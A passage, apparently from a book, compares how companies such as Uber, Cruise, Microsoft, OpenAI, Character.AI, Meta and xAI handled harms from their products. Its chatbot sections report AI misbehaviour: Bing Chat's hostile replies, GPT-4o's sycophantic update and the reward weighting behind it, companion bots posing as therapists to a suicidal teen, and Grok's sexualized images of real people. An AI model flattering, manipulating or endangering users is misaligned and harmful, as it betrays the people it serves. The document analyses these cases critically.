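In 2018 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, looked more careful than Uber. Cruise put two people in each test car (Fortune, 2019). By the fall of 2023 it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, in competition with Waymo.

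On October 2 of that year, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise fairly said that a person had caused the first collision, but it did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging, although senior employees knew of it by the next day. Cruise played them a video of the accident, but a law firm it later hired found that connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that employees did not describe aloud what those officials may have missed.

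California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The chief executive resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The software error might have led to a recall and a few difficult months, but concealing it did much more damage because regulators could no longer rely on what the company told them.

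Tesla's Autopilot, a different kind of product, assists a driver who must watch the road at all times. In April 2019 a man in Key Largo, Florida, was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through an intersection, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

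The jury thus divided the blame between an inattentive driver and the company that relied on his attention, much as the NTSB had done in Tempe. Tesla had also been warned two years before the Key Largo crash. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida the previous year, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. But a verdict on one accident doesn't establish how safe Autopilot is on average, and nobody can simply rank Tesla's customers against Waymo's driverless cars, because they drive on different roads under different conditions.

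### Why some companies took more care

Arizona's weak rules helped Uber take risks, but they can't explain why Uber and Waymo behaved differently, since Waymo tested under the same rules. A shortage of money is not a convincing explanation either. Uber had over a thousand people working on its cars, and General Motors spent billions on Cruise.

Time is a more likely explanation. Google's project was eleven years old when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, while Uber's unit was three years old when Herzberg died. The New York Times reported that week that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that employees were under pressure to prepare a smooth demonstration ride for the new chief executive. It also reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600.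 Companies count interventions differently, and a developer can reduce the number by letting its system continue in doubtful situations. But a gap that large suggests Uber had much more reason than Waymo to keep a second person in the car.

Leadership mattered as well. Uber's managers had decided that nobody needed to work on safety full time, but within nine months of the crash they had decided that someone did. Cruise shows that a company can also become less careful. These comparisons cannot isolate a single cause, because there are only a few companies and they differ in several ways.

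Two other factors affect all of these companies and help explain why they differ from social networks. The first is that crash victims are easy to identify, and a car records what it did. It was clear that Uber's car had hit Herzberg, whereas researchers still cannot say how much Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar. The second is that a state can take a permit away in days. California stopped Cruise in three weeks and Waymo's freeway trips within two days of the last reported incidents, while litigants spent years arguing over whether Section 230 allowed lawsuits against Facebook and Instagram at all. Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so the market gave Uber little reason to protect people like her, and investigators and regulators gave it one only after she died.

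This makes "Silicon Valley" a poor category for predicting how a technology company will behave. Waymo and YouTube both belong to Alphabet, yet Waymo spent years testing before it carried the public without a driver, while YouTube turned down an inexpensive limit on its recommendations. A company's deadlines, its managers and the power of its regulators are better predictors of its behavior than its location.

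The comparison also only partly supports the reassuring view. Waymo's engineers made a dangerous machine safer before and during its use, and self-driving cars have so far improved through accidents small enough to study, as turbojets did. But Uber's engineers had similar training and access to the same research, and Herzberg was not protected because the company had given nobody the job of acting on what they knew.

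### The four questions

Uber had warnings from inside the company. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones in its cars and fired nine. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed executives and lawyers that the cars were routinely in accidents, The Information reported that December. Tesla's clearest warning came from the NTSB in 2017, and Waymo's came from its own incidents in May 2026.

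Uber's simplest precaution was a second operator in each car. Paying that person's wages would have meant running fewer cars or testing more slowly. Reviewing the recordings it already had would have cost even less. Keeping Volvo's automatic braking on required some engineering, which Uber completed within nine months. For Waymo, staying off freeways until it had a reliable fix would have meant longer trips for passengers and less revenue.

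Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely watched the recordings and restored its precautions only after someone died. Cruise used precautions in testing but misled regulators after an accident. Waymo expanded slowly and published unusually detailed data, but it twice relied on software updates that did not solve the problem.

The evidence for Uber's part in Herzberg's death is stronger than the evidence against any of the social networks, because the NTSB had the car's data and access to the company. Still, nobody can be sure that a second operator would have looked up in time. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries on city streets is also strong, but we can't yet conclude much from it about deaths or freeway driving.

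## Microsoft, from Windows security to chatbots

Uber became more careful after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, but it gave up its self-driving unit less than three years later, so nobody can say how long the care would have lasted. Microsoft has a much longer record. In 2002 it stopped work on Windows to look for security flaws, and it then made security checks compulsory for most of its software. It later released two chatbots that embarrassed it within days. Two decades after the Windows pause, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email, and a government board called the company's security culture inadequate.

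### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, often through a flaw in software they share. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft products in 2001. Microsoft later said that these worms and an earlier attack called "I Love You" led to its change of direction (Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*).

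Within months of Windows XP's release in 2001, somebody found a serious flaw in it. So many customers called Microsoft that they strained the local telephone network. The company had to bus in engineers to help, many of them from the team building the next version of Windows, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014).

That December, Michael Howard, who had just co-written a book on secure programming, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder and chairman. Gates read the book within days. On January 15, 2002, he emailed every full-time employee to say that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security."

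His reasons were largely commercial. Microsoft was about to stake its future on .NET, a set of tools for building internet services, and Gates warned that "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software." The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with some scorn. Gates praised a change to the Outlook email program that stopped viruses from spreading, but the Register pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) welcomed the goal but warned that trust "has to be earned."

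### Two months without new code

In February 2002 the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system, later named Windows Server 2003. It planned to spend one month on training and reviewing existing code (Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). The review took 8,500 engineers nearly two months, and Microsoft delayed the product.

That July, Gates told customers that the security effort had cost more than $100 million in six months, mostly because of the halt. That was about 7 percent of the quarterly profit Microsoft had just reported, which was more than $1.5 billion. Fisher (2002) called the cost "hardly ruinous" in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*.

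For society as a whole, the halt probably saved more money than it cost. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites a 2010 estimate that cleaning up after one security incident costs about $300,000 on average. At that rate, preventing a few hundred incidents would have covered the cost of the halt, though much of the saving would have gone to Microsoft's customers.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

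A single review cannot find flaws in code written afterward, so Microsoft turned the emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who worked on it, described its steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005).

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Planning | A central security team assigns the product an adviser, who stays with it until release |
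| Design | Engineers list the ways into the program and work out how an attacker could use each one |
| Writing code | Programmers follow safety rules, scan the code for common mistakes and feed the program malformed data |
| Testing | The product team searches old and new code for flaws while users try a trial version |
| Release | The central team reviews the product, normally two to six months before it is finished |
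| Support | Engineers repair flaws that outsiders report and look for the underlying cause |

Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered the design stage the most valuable. Suppose a team is building a program that displays photographs. The engineers ask who could send it a file and what a malicious file might do. They may realize that a file listing a false size could cause the program to overwrite its own memory, so they prevent the flaw by writing a check for false sizes before anyone writes the display code.

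Lipner and Howard wrote that trying to break into the finished product, by contrast, was "not the way to achieve security." If the final test turned up many flaws, the team should go back and find out why the earlier steps had missed them. Microsoft had tested Windows and learned that testing at the end was not enough, which complicates Steven Pinker's assurance that engineers test technology before they use it.

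By 2005 the process was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal data, was used in organizations or connected to the internet. Games for very young children were among the few exceptions. People outside the product team did the final review, and they had less reason to care about the launch date. Uber had nobody in that role when it removed the second operator from its test cars.

### Did the flaws become rarer?

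The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it repairs a flaw in released software. Lipner and Howard reported fewer serious bulletins in the first year of Windows Server 2003, which had gone through most of the new process, than in the first year of Windows 2000, which had not. Microsoft issued only one bulletin in two years for the new system's web server, a successor to the software that Code Red attacked, and the flaw was in a component that Windows did not install by default.

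They admitted it was too early for firm claims. They were also evaluating their own employer, which decides what goes into a bulletin and can cover several flaws in one. And comparing two products can't separate the effect of the process from other differences between them.

Counts for the whole company are less helpful. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) gives 100 bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002. Nearly everything customers were running in 2002 predated the review, and new precautions don't protect old software that people keep using, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the review worked. The article also quoted an expert who called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for Microsoft security. Ten days after the article appeared, the Slammer worm spread around the world through Microsoft database servers whose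 owners had not installed a patch from the previous summer.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft meant it to chat like a young American and learn from the people who talked to it. Some users taught it racist and sexist abuse or told it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. On March 25 Peter Lee, the head of research, said the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

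Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The company had some reason for confidence, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, had been popular in China since 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes how millions of young people confided in it. But China censors its internet heavily, while Twitter in 2016 was full of people who enjoyed provoking outrage, so XiaoIce's success was weak evidence of how Twitter users would treat Tay.

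No specific warning about Tay has come to light. But for more than a decade, Microsoft had required its Windows engineers to ask how a malicious user might exploit a product. Tay did little lasting damage, and Microsoft acted quickly once it saw the problem.

### Bing Chat

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Some of them soon published hostile and bizarre conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that he was not happily married, and it spoke of wanting to steal nuclear codes. It sometimes called itself Sydney, a code name from its development.

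The worst replies tended to come late in long conversations. On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day, and later relaxed the limits. The fix took days and cost very little, so Microsoft could presumably have launched with it.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be impossible to discover in the lab. But on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot named Sydney, which was then in a trial. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed" (The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird and launched it*).

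Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled the ones people saw in February. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, and said it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020, with "earlier models." One complaint on a support forum also doesn't prove that anyone who could have delayed the launch had read it.

Other reports suggest that the warnings reached higher levels at Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, into Bing without more training. A year later, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and then confirmed it.

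Microsoft was in a hurry to compete with Google, which dominated search. On launch day its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Competition is a common explanation for skipped precautions, and the remark is good evidence of how competitive Microsoft's leaders felt, but it doesn't prove that the company skipped a particular test in order to win. There is also no good evidence that the chatbot's conversations injured anyone, as there is for some later chatbots.

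### A key from 2016

Three months after the launch of Bing Chat, hackers began reading email on Microsoft's servers. They belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China. The main account of the intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks for the US government.

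When someone signs in to email, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass that gives that person access to their mail. The system signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts, so companies replace their keys regularly to limit the damage from a theft.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mail too. The hackers could have opened almost any account on the service. They broke into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

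The Board asked other cloud companies how they protected such systems.

| Precaution | Microsoft's consumer system | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Replace keys automatically | Staff replaced them by hand, then stopped in 2021 | Google automated this where it could |
| Check that the company issued each token | Accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | Google relied as far as possible on tokens it had recorded |
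| Limit what one key can open | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, businesses too | Amazon and Oracle gave customers separate keys |

The Board took these descriptions from the rivals themselves, who had an interest in looking good. But Microsoft's practice was seriously flawed even without the comparison. It had stopped replacing the keys after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

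The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because it had paid extra for detailed logs of who opened its mail and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Most of the other victims had no such logs. Microsoft's commercial decision to charge more for them left customers less able to notice the company's mistakes.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a file that a computer saved when it crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key, and it told the Board so in November. It did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft otherwise cooperated fully. When the review ended, it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

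The Board concluded that the theft "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul." It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that the company had "drifted away from this ethos."

### Security first, again

Microsoft had announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board reported. In *Security above all else* (2024), the company promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on security progress. In a memo quoted by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nadella told employees facing a tradeoff between security and another priority to "Do security." Gates had written much the same 22 years earlier. Microsoft also appointed 13 deputy security chiefs, most of them to oversee security in particular engineering divisions.

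The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider putting new features aside until security improved substantially. Microsoft called its program the largest security engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected this claim because Microsoft had halted development of its main products in 2002 but did not do so this time. The writer still thought the company was sincere about improving.

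Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report from July, states that a sign-in method that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages, now covers 99.97 percent of the company's combinations of users and devices. It also states that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. The company's leaders say the security effort is producing results (Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*).

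Microsoft supplied all of those numbers, and they measure precautions rather than break-ins. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. The Board was the most obvious body to check Microsoft's progress, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

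Microsoft also has a new head of security, Hayete Gallot, who replaced Charlie Bell. Bell led the initiative and now works on engineering quality (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*). PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Gallot had replaced several top executives and was steering the business toward AI security products. The changes may help, but selling security products can distract from protecting Microsoft's own systems.

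### Did Microsoft forget, or had only Windows learned?

One reading of this history is that companies learn when the harm falls on customers who can leave. This explains Microsoft's response in 2002 well. Customers were furious about the worms. Few could easily give up Windows on their desktops, but the product Microsoft halted was a server, and companies choosing a server could buy Linux or Unix instead.

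It explains 2023 less well, because customers bore the harm then too. Customers' freedom to leave makes a company careful only about dangers that customers can see. Microsoft's customers could not see that it was using an old key, so they could not have left in protest before the theft. Moving a government department's email to another company is also slow and expensive.

Bing doesn't fit this reading well. Its users could switch to Google in seconds, yet that didn't make Microsoft cautious. Bing had only a few percent of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose from a failed launch and possibly a lot to gain from a successful one. Users' ability to switch may still explain why Microsoft fixed the chatbot so quickly once people complained.

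The other reading is that lessons stay in one department and fade. There is good evidence that they stay in one department, but less evidence that they fade. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its business sign-in system and intended to do the same in its consumer system, which did much the same job, but had not done so by 2023. Unmitigated Risk judged in 2024 that the Windows team still seemed to be doing well relative to its peers, and Microsoft says the Security Development Lifecycle remains fundamental to its products.

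The evidence that Microsoft's precautions decayed is weaker. The Board wrote that Microsoft had drifted, but the consumer sign-in system was more than 20 years old and may never have had the attention that Windows got. The lifecycle was also designed mainly for writing software, whereas replacing keys is part of running a service. The clearest sign of decay is Microsoft's 2021 decision, after an outage, to stop replacing keys, but even that had some basis in Gates's memo, which listed availability before security among its aims.

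So the part of Microsoft that learned the lesson of 2002 seems to have retained it fairly well, but the lesson did not reliably spread to newer products, including the chatbots. Engineers following the lifecycle learned to stop attackers from taking over a program, but Tay and Bing Chat could misbehave without a break-in. A good record in one part of a company is therefore weak evidence of how the company will handle a new kind of product.

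### The four questions

By 2002, Microsoft had years of complaints and two destructive worms as warnings. For Bing Chat, it had at least one public complaint and, according to the Wall Street Journal, advice from OpenAI. The warnings before the 2023 theft came from attacks on other companies. Security researchers link Storm-0558 to break-ins at Google and more than twenty other companies in 2009 and at the security firm RSA in 2011. Microsoft's major rivals had strengthened their systems in response to those attacks.

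The review of Windows cost over $100 million and delayed a product. Limiting Bing's conversations would have cost almost nothing, and testing Tay with a small group of hostile volunteers would have been cheap. Automating key replacement would have taken engineers away from other work, but Microsoft had already built the technology for its business customers.

Microsoft took an expensive precaution in 2002, after the worms, and made it permanent. It released both chatbots without adequate safeguards and reacted within days. It gave up a precaution it already had for its signing keys, and began an overhaul only after a series of serious break-ins.

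The emails were certainly stolen, and the evidence that Microsoft's errors made the theft possible is very strong, because the company cooperated with the Board and conceded most of the facts. The 2002 reforms probably helped, but their benefits are poorly measured. The chatbots' misbehavior is well documented, but it harmed Microsoft's reputation more than it harmed the public.

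## Chatbots and children

Bing Chat's bizarre conversations in 2023 mainly embarrassed Microsoft, but parents have since blamed other chatbots for the deaths of their children. The makers of those chatbots could have learned from Facebook's research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, the year before Character.AI and ChatGPT reached the public.

AI companies have added protections for teenagers sooner than Meta did on Instagram, but usually only after a death, a lawsuit or a scandal.

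### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, who may play friends, teachers or lovers. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it because of safety concerns. Harrison Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that they left and launched their own product in 2022. Futurism quotes Shazeer's complaint that there is "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun."

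Italy's data protection agency gave an early public warning about such products in February 2023, when it barred Replika, another companion chatbot, from using Italians' personal data. The agency cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and objected that Replika did not check users' ages (Pollina and Semeraro, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). The order did not bind Character.AI, but any maker of companion chatbots could recognize the danger it described.

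Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after growing deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had posed as his romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She also said the company had marketed the app as safe for children 12 and older.

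Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. On the same day, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. It first limited them to two hours a day, and the ban took effect by November 25, 2025 (Fortune (2025)).

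Even that precaution had a downside for some teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses products for children, argued in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that weaning them off more gradually would be safer. Once a company has let lonely children grow attached to a chatbot, abruptly switching it off risks distressing them further.

The defendants in Garcia's lawsuit argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on those grounds (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)). She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google. But she assumed for the ruling that Garcia's account was true,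 so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

A jury didn't decide the question either. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The messages are still better evidence than most of what plaintiffs had against Instagram, because they record exactly what the product told a child. Minutes before Setzer died, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it. But nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

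Harrison Dupré points to an April 2024 paper in which researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory warned that humanlike chatbots could manipulate vulnerable users, especially children, even into suicide. The paper appeared two months after Setzer's death and four months before Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models.

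Google's original caution is important evidence for both sides of the track-record argument. Google declined to release a chatbot it considered unsafe, as Yann LeCun would expect. Its engineers then released a similar one elsewhere, so one company's precaution delayed the product but did not keep it from the public.

### A company that lost money anyway

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that the market punishes unsafe products.

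State attorneys general worried about what a buyer would do with the business. In a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they cited Kentucky's claim that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The real number of minors was probably higher, since children can lie about their age. The states also pointed out that the ban on open-ended chats was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

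In November the bankruptcy court approved rules for an auction (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). The states had asked that all users get a chance to delete their data before any sale.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the researchers' term for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers.

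OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly. In March, its leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The results of those tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

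The numbers were misleading in this case because users' liking for the update was part of the problem. Still, it is understandable that managers trusted them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd behavior is common in new models and hard to pin down, so relying on a tester's impression feels risky.

### How approval becomes flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. In the April update, OpenAI added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company said the changes weakened its main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism).

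A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan, and the model could reply with honest criticism or with flattery. Developers combine two scores, giving user approval a weight of *w*:

total = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user approval

| Reply | Main score | User approval | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
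| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favors the honest reply at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight, although neither reply has changed and nobody at the company wanted a chatbot that flatters. The two replies tie when *w* is one-third, so a fairly small change in *w* near that point can reverse which one training favors.

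Dependence is harder to detect from such a score than flattery is. People rate one reply at a time, so someone who feels understood may click thumbs-up, and he is unlikely to go back and change that rating if he has stopped seeing his friends six months later. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

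The problem extends beyond one update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, attributes their people-pleasing to this later stage of training at the leading developers. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that were more likely to distort their beliefs or decisions. A company that trains on ratings alone would therefore reward some of the most worrying conversations.

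Training a chatbot on users' approval resembles ranking posts by engagement, except that the training changes what the chatbot writes to each user, while YouTube's recommendation system could only choose among videos that people had made. Approval does not explain every harmful conversation, because a Character.AI chatbot may also cause harm by doing exactly what a teenager asks, such as playing a jealous lover.

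### The Raine lawsuit and those that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had used a version of GPT-4o from before the flattering update. That update came two weeks after his death and can't have contributed to it, though people often discuss the two together.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in another, so the two accounts do not fully contradict each other.

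When Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It already had good reason to know this from Bing Chat, which used one of its models. Bing Chat is stronger evidence that OpenAI missed a warning than the March 2025 emails, which reached the company only weeks before Raine died. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025.

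Many more lawsuits followed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

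The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent investigations. Families and other individuals have also sued. A Lebanese father who blames ChatGPT for the suicide of his 15-year-old son brought one of 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The claims in these complaints are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote.

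There is better evidence that OpenAI still felt pressure to raise engagement after it had learned about the danger. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. Users were not connecting well enough with the newer, safer model, and the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year (The Decoder, citing the New York Times). Wanting more users is normal for a business and doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to get them. But critics blame the same incentive for the behavior of social networks.

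### Meta's written rules

In the cases of Character.AI and OpenAI, critics mostly complain of missing safeguards. Meta, by contrast, had written rules that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to an internal document that Reuters reported on in August 2025 (Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026)). Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

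Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. A congressional investigation followed. Meta had already had a public warning in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors.

Messages that New Mexico filed in court in January 2026 suggest that Meta's safety staff had already objected in early 2024 to chatbots designed for romantic companionship. Meta said the state had picked misleading excerpts. In the same month as the filing, the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

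The document is strong evidence of Meta's standards because the company admitted writing it. It does not show how many children had such conversations or how they were affected. Still, Meta had by then spent four years defending Instagram's treatment of teenagers, and deleting a paragraph from a rulebook would have taken almost no effort.

### Grok's sexualized images

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often posted the altered pictures publicly, and some of them showed children.

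The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's pictures and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is a longtime critic of X, which once sued it unsuccessfully, and its count included images of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones. But the scale is not seriously in doubt, because the New York Times separately estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

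xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025, consumer groups had asked American regulators to investigate a "spicy" setting in its image generator because people could use it to make sexual images of others without consent. xAI restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. Within a week, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain had opened an investigation, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reporters still obtained such images from Grok in February.

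Most of the victims had not asked Grok for anything, so the harm was an externality, unlike the harm to a teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot. The cause is also much easier to establish. Making and publishing the picture was itself the injury, so investigators do not have to work out what a girl's life would have been like without Grok.

### How common is serious harm?

Nobody can answer this question from lawsuits, because most people who are harmed never sue and some who sue may be wrong about the cause. Companies have far more information. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of three problems.

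| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder puts the total for the three groups at about three million people a week, though some people may belong to more than one. The figures measure signs of distress and don't show that ChatGPT caused it. About 5 percent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many suicidal users. Unsafe replies could still reach a very large group of vulnerable people.

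Sharma and colleagues judged that about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. That rate is low, but it would mean hundreds of such conversations in every million. The researchers assessed only the potential for harm, because they could not follow users to find out what happened to them.

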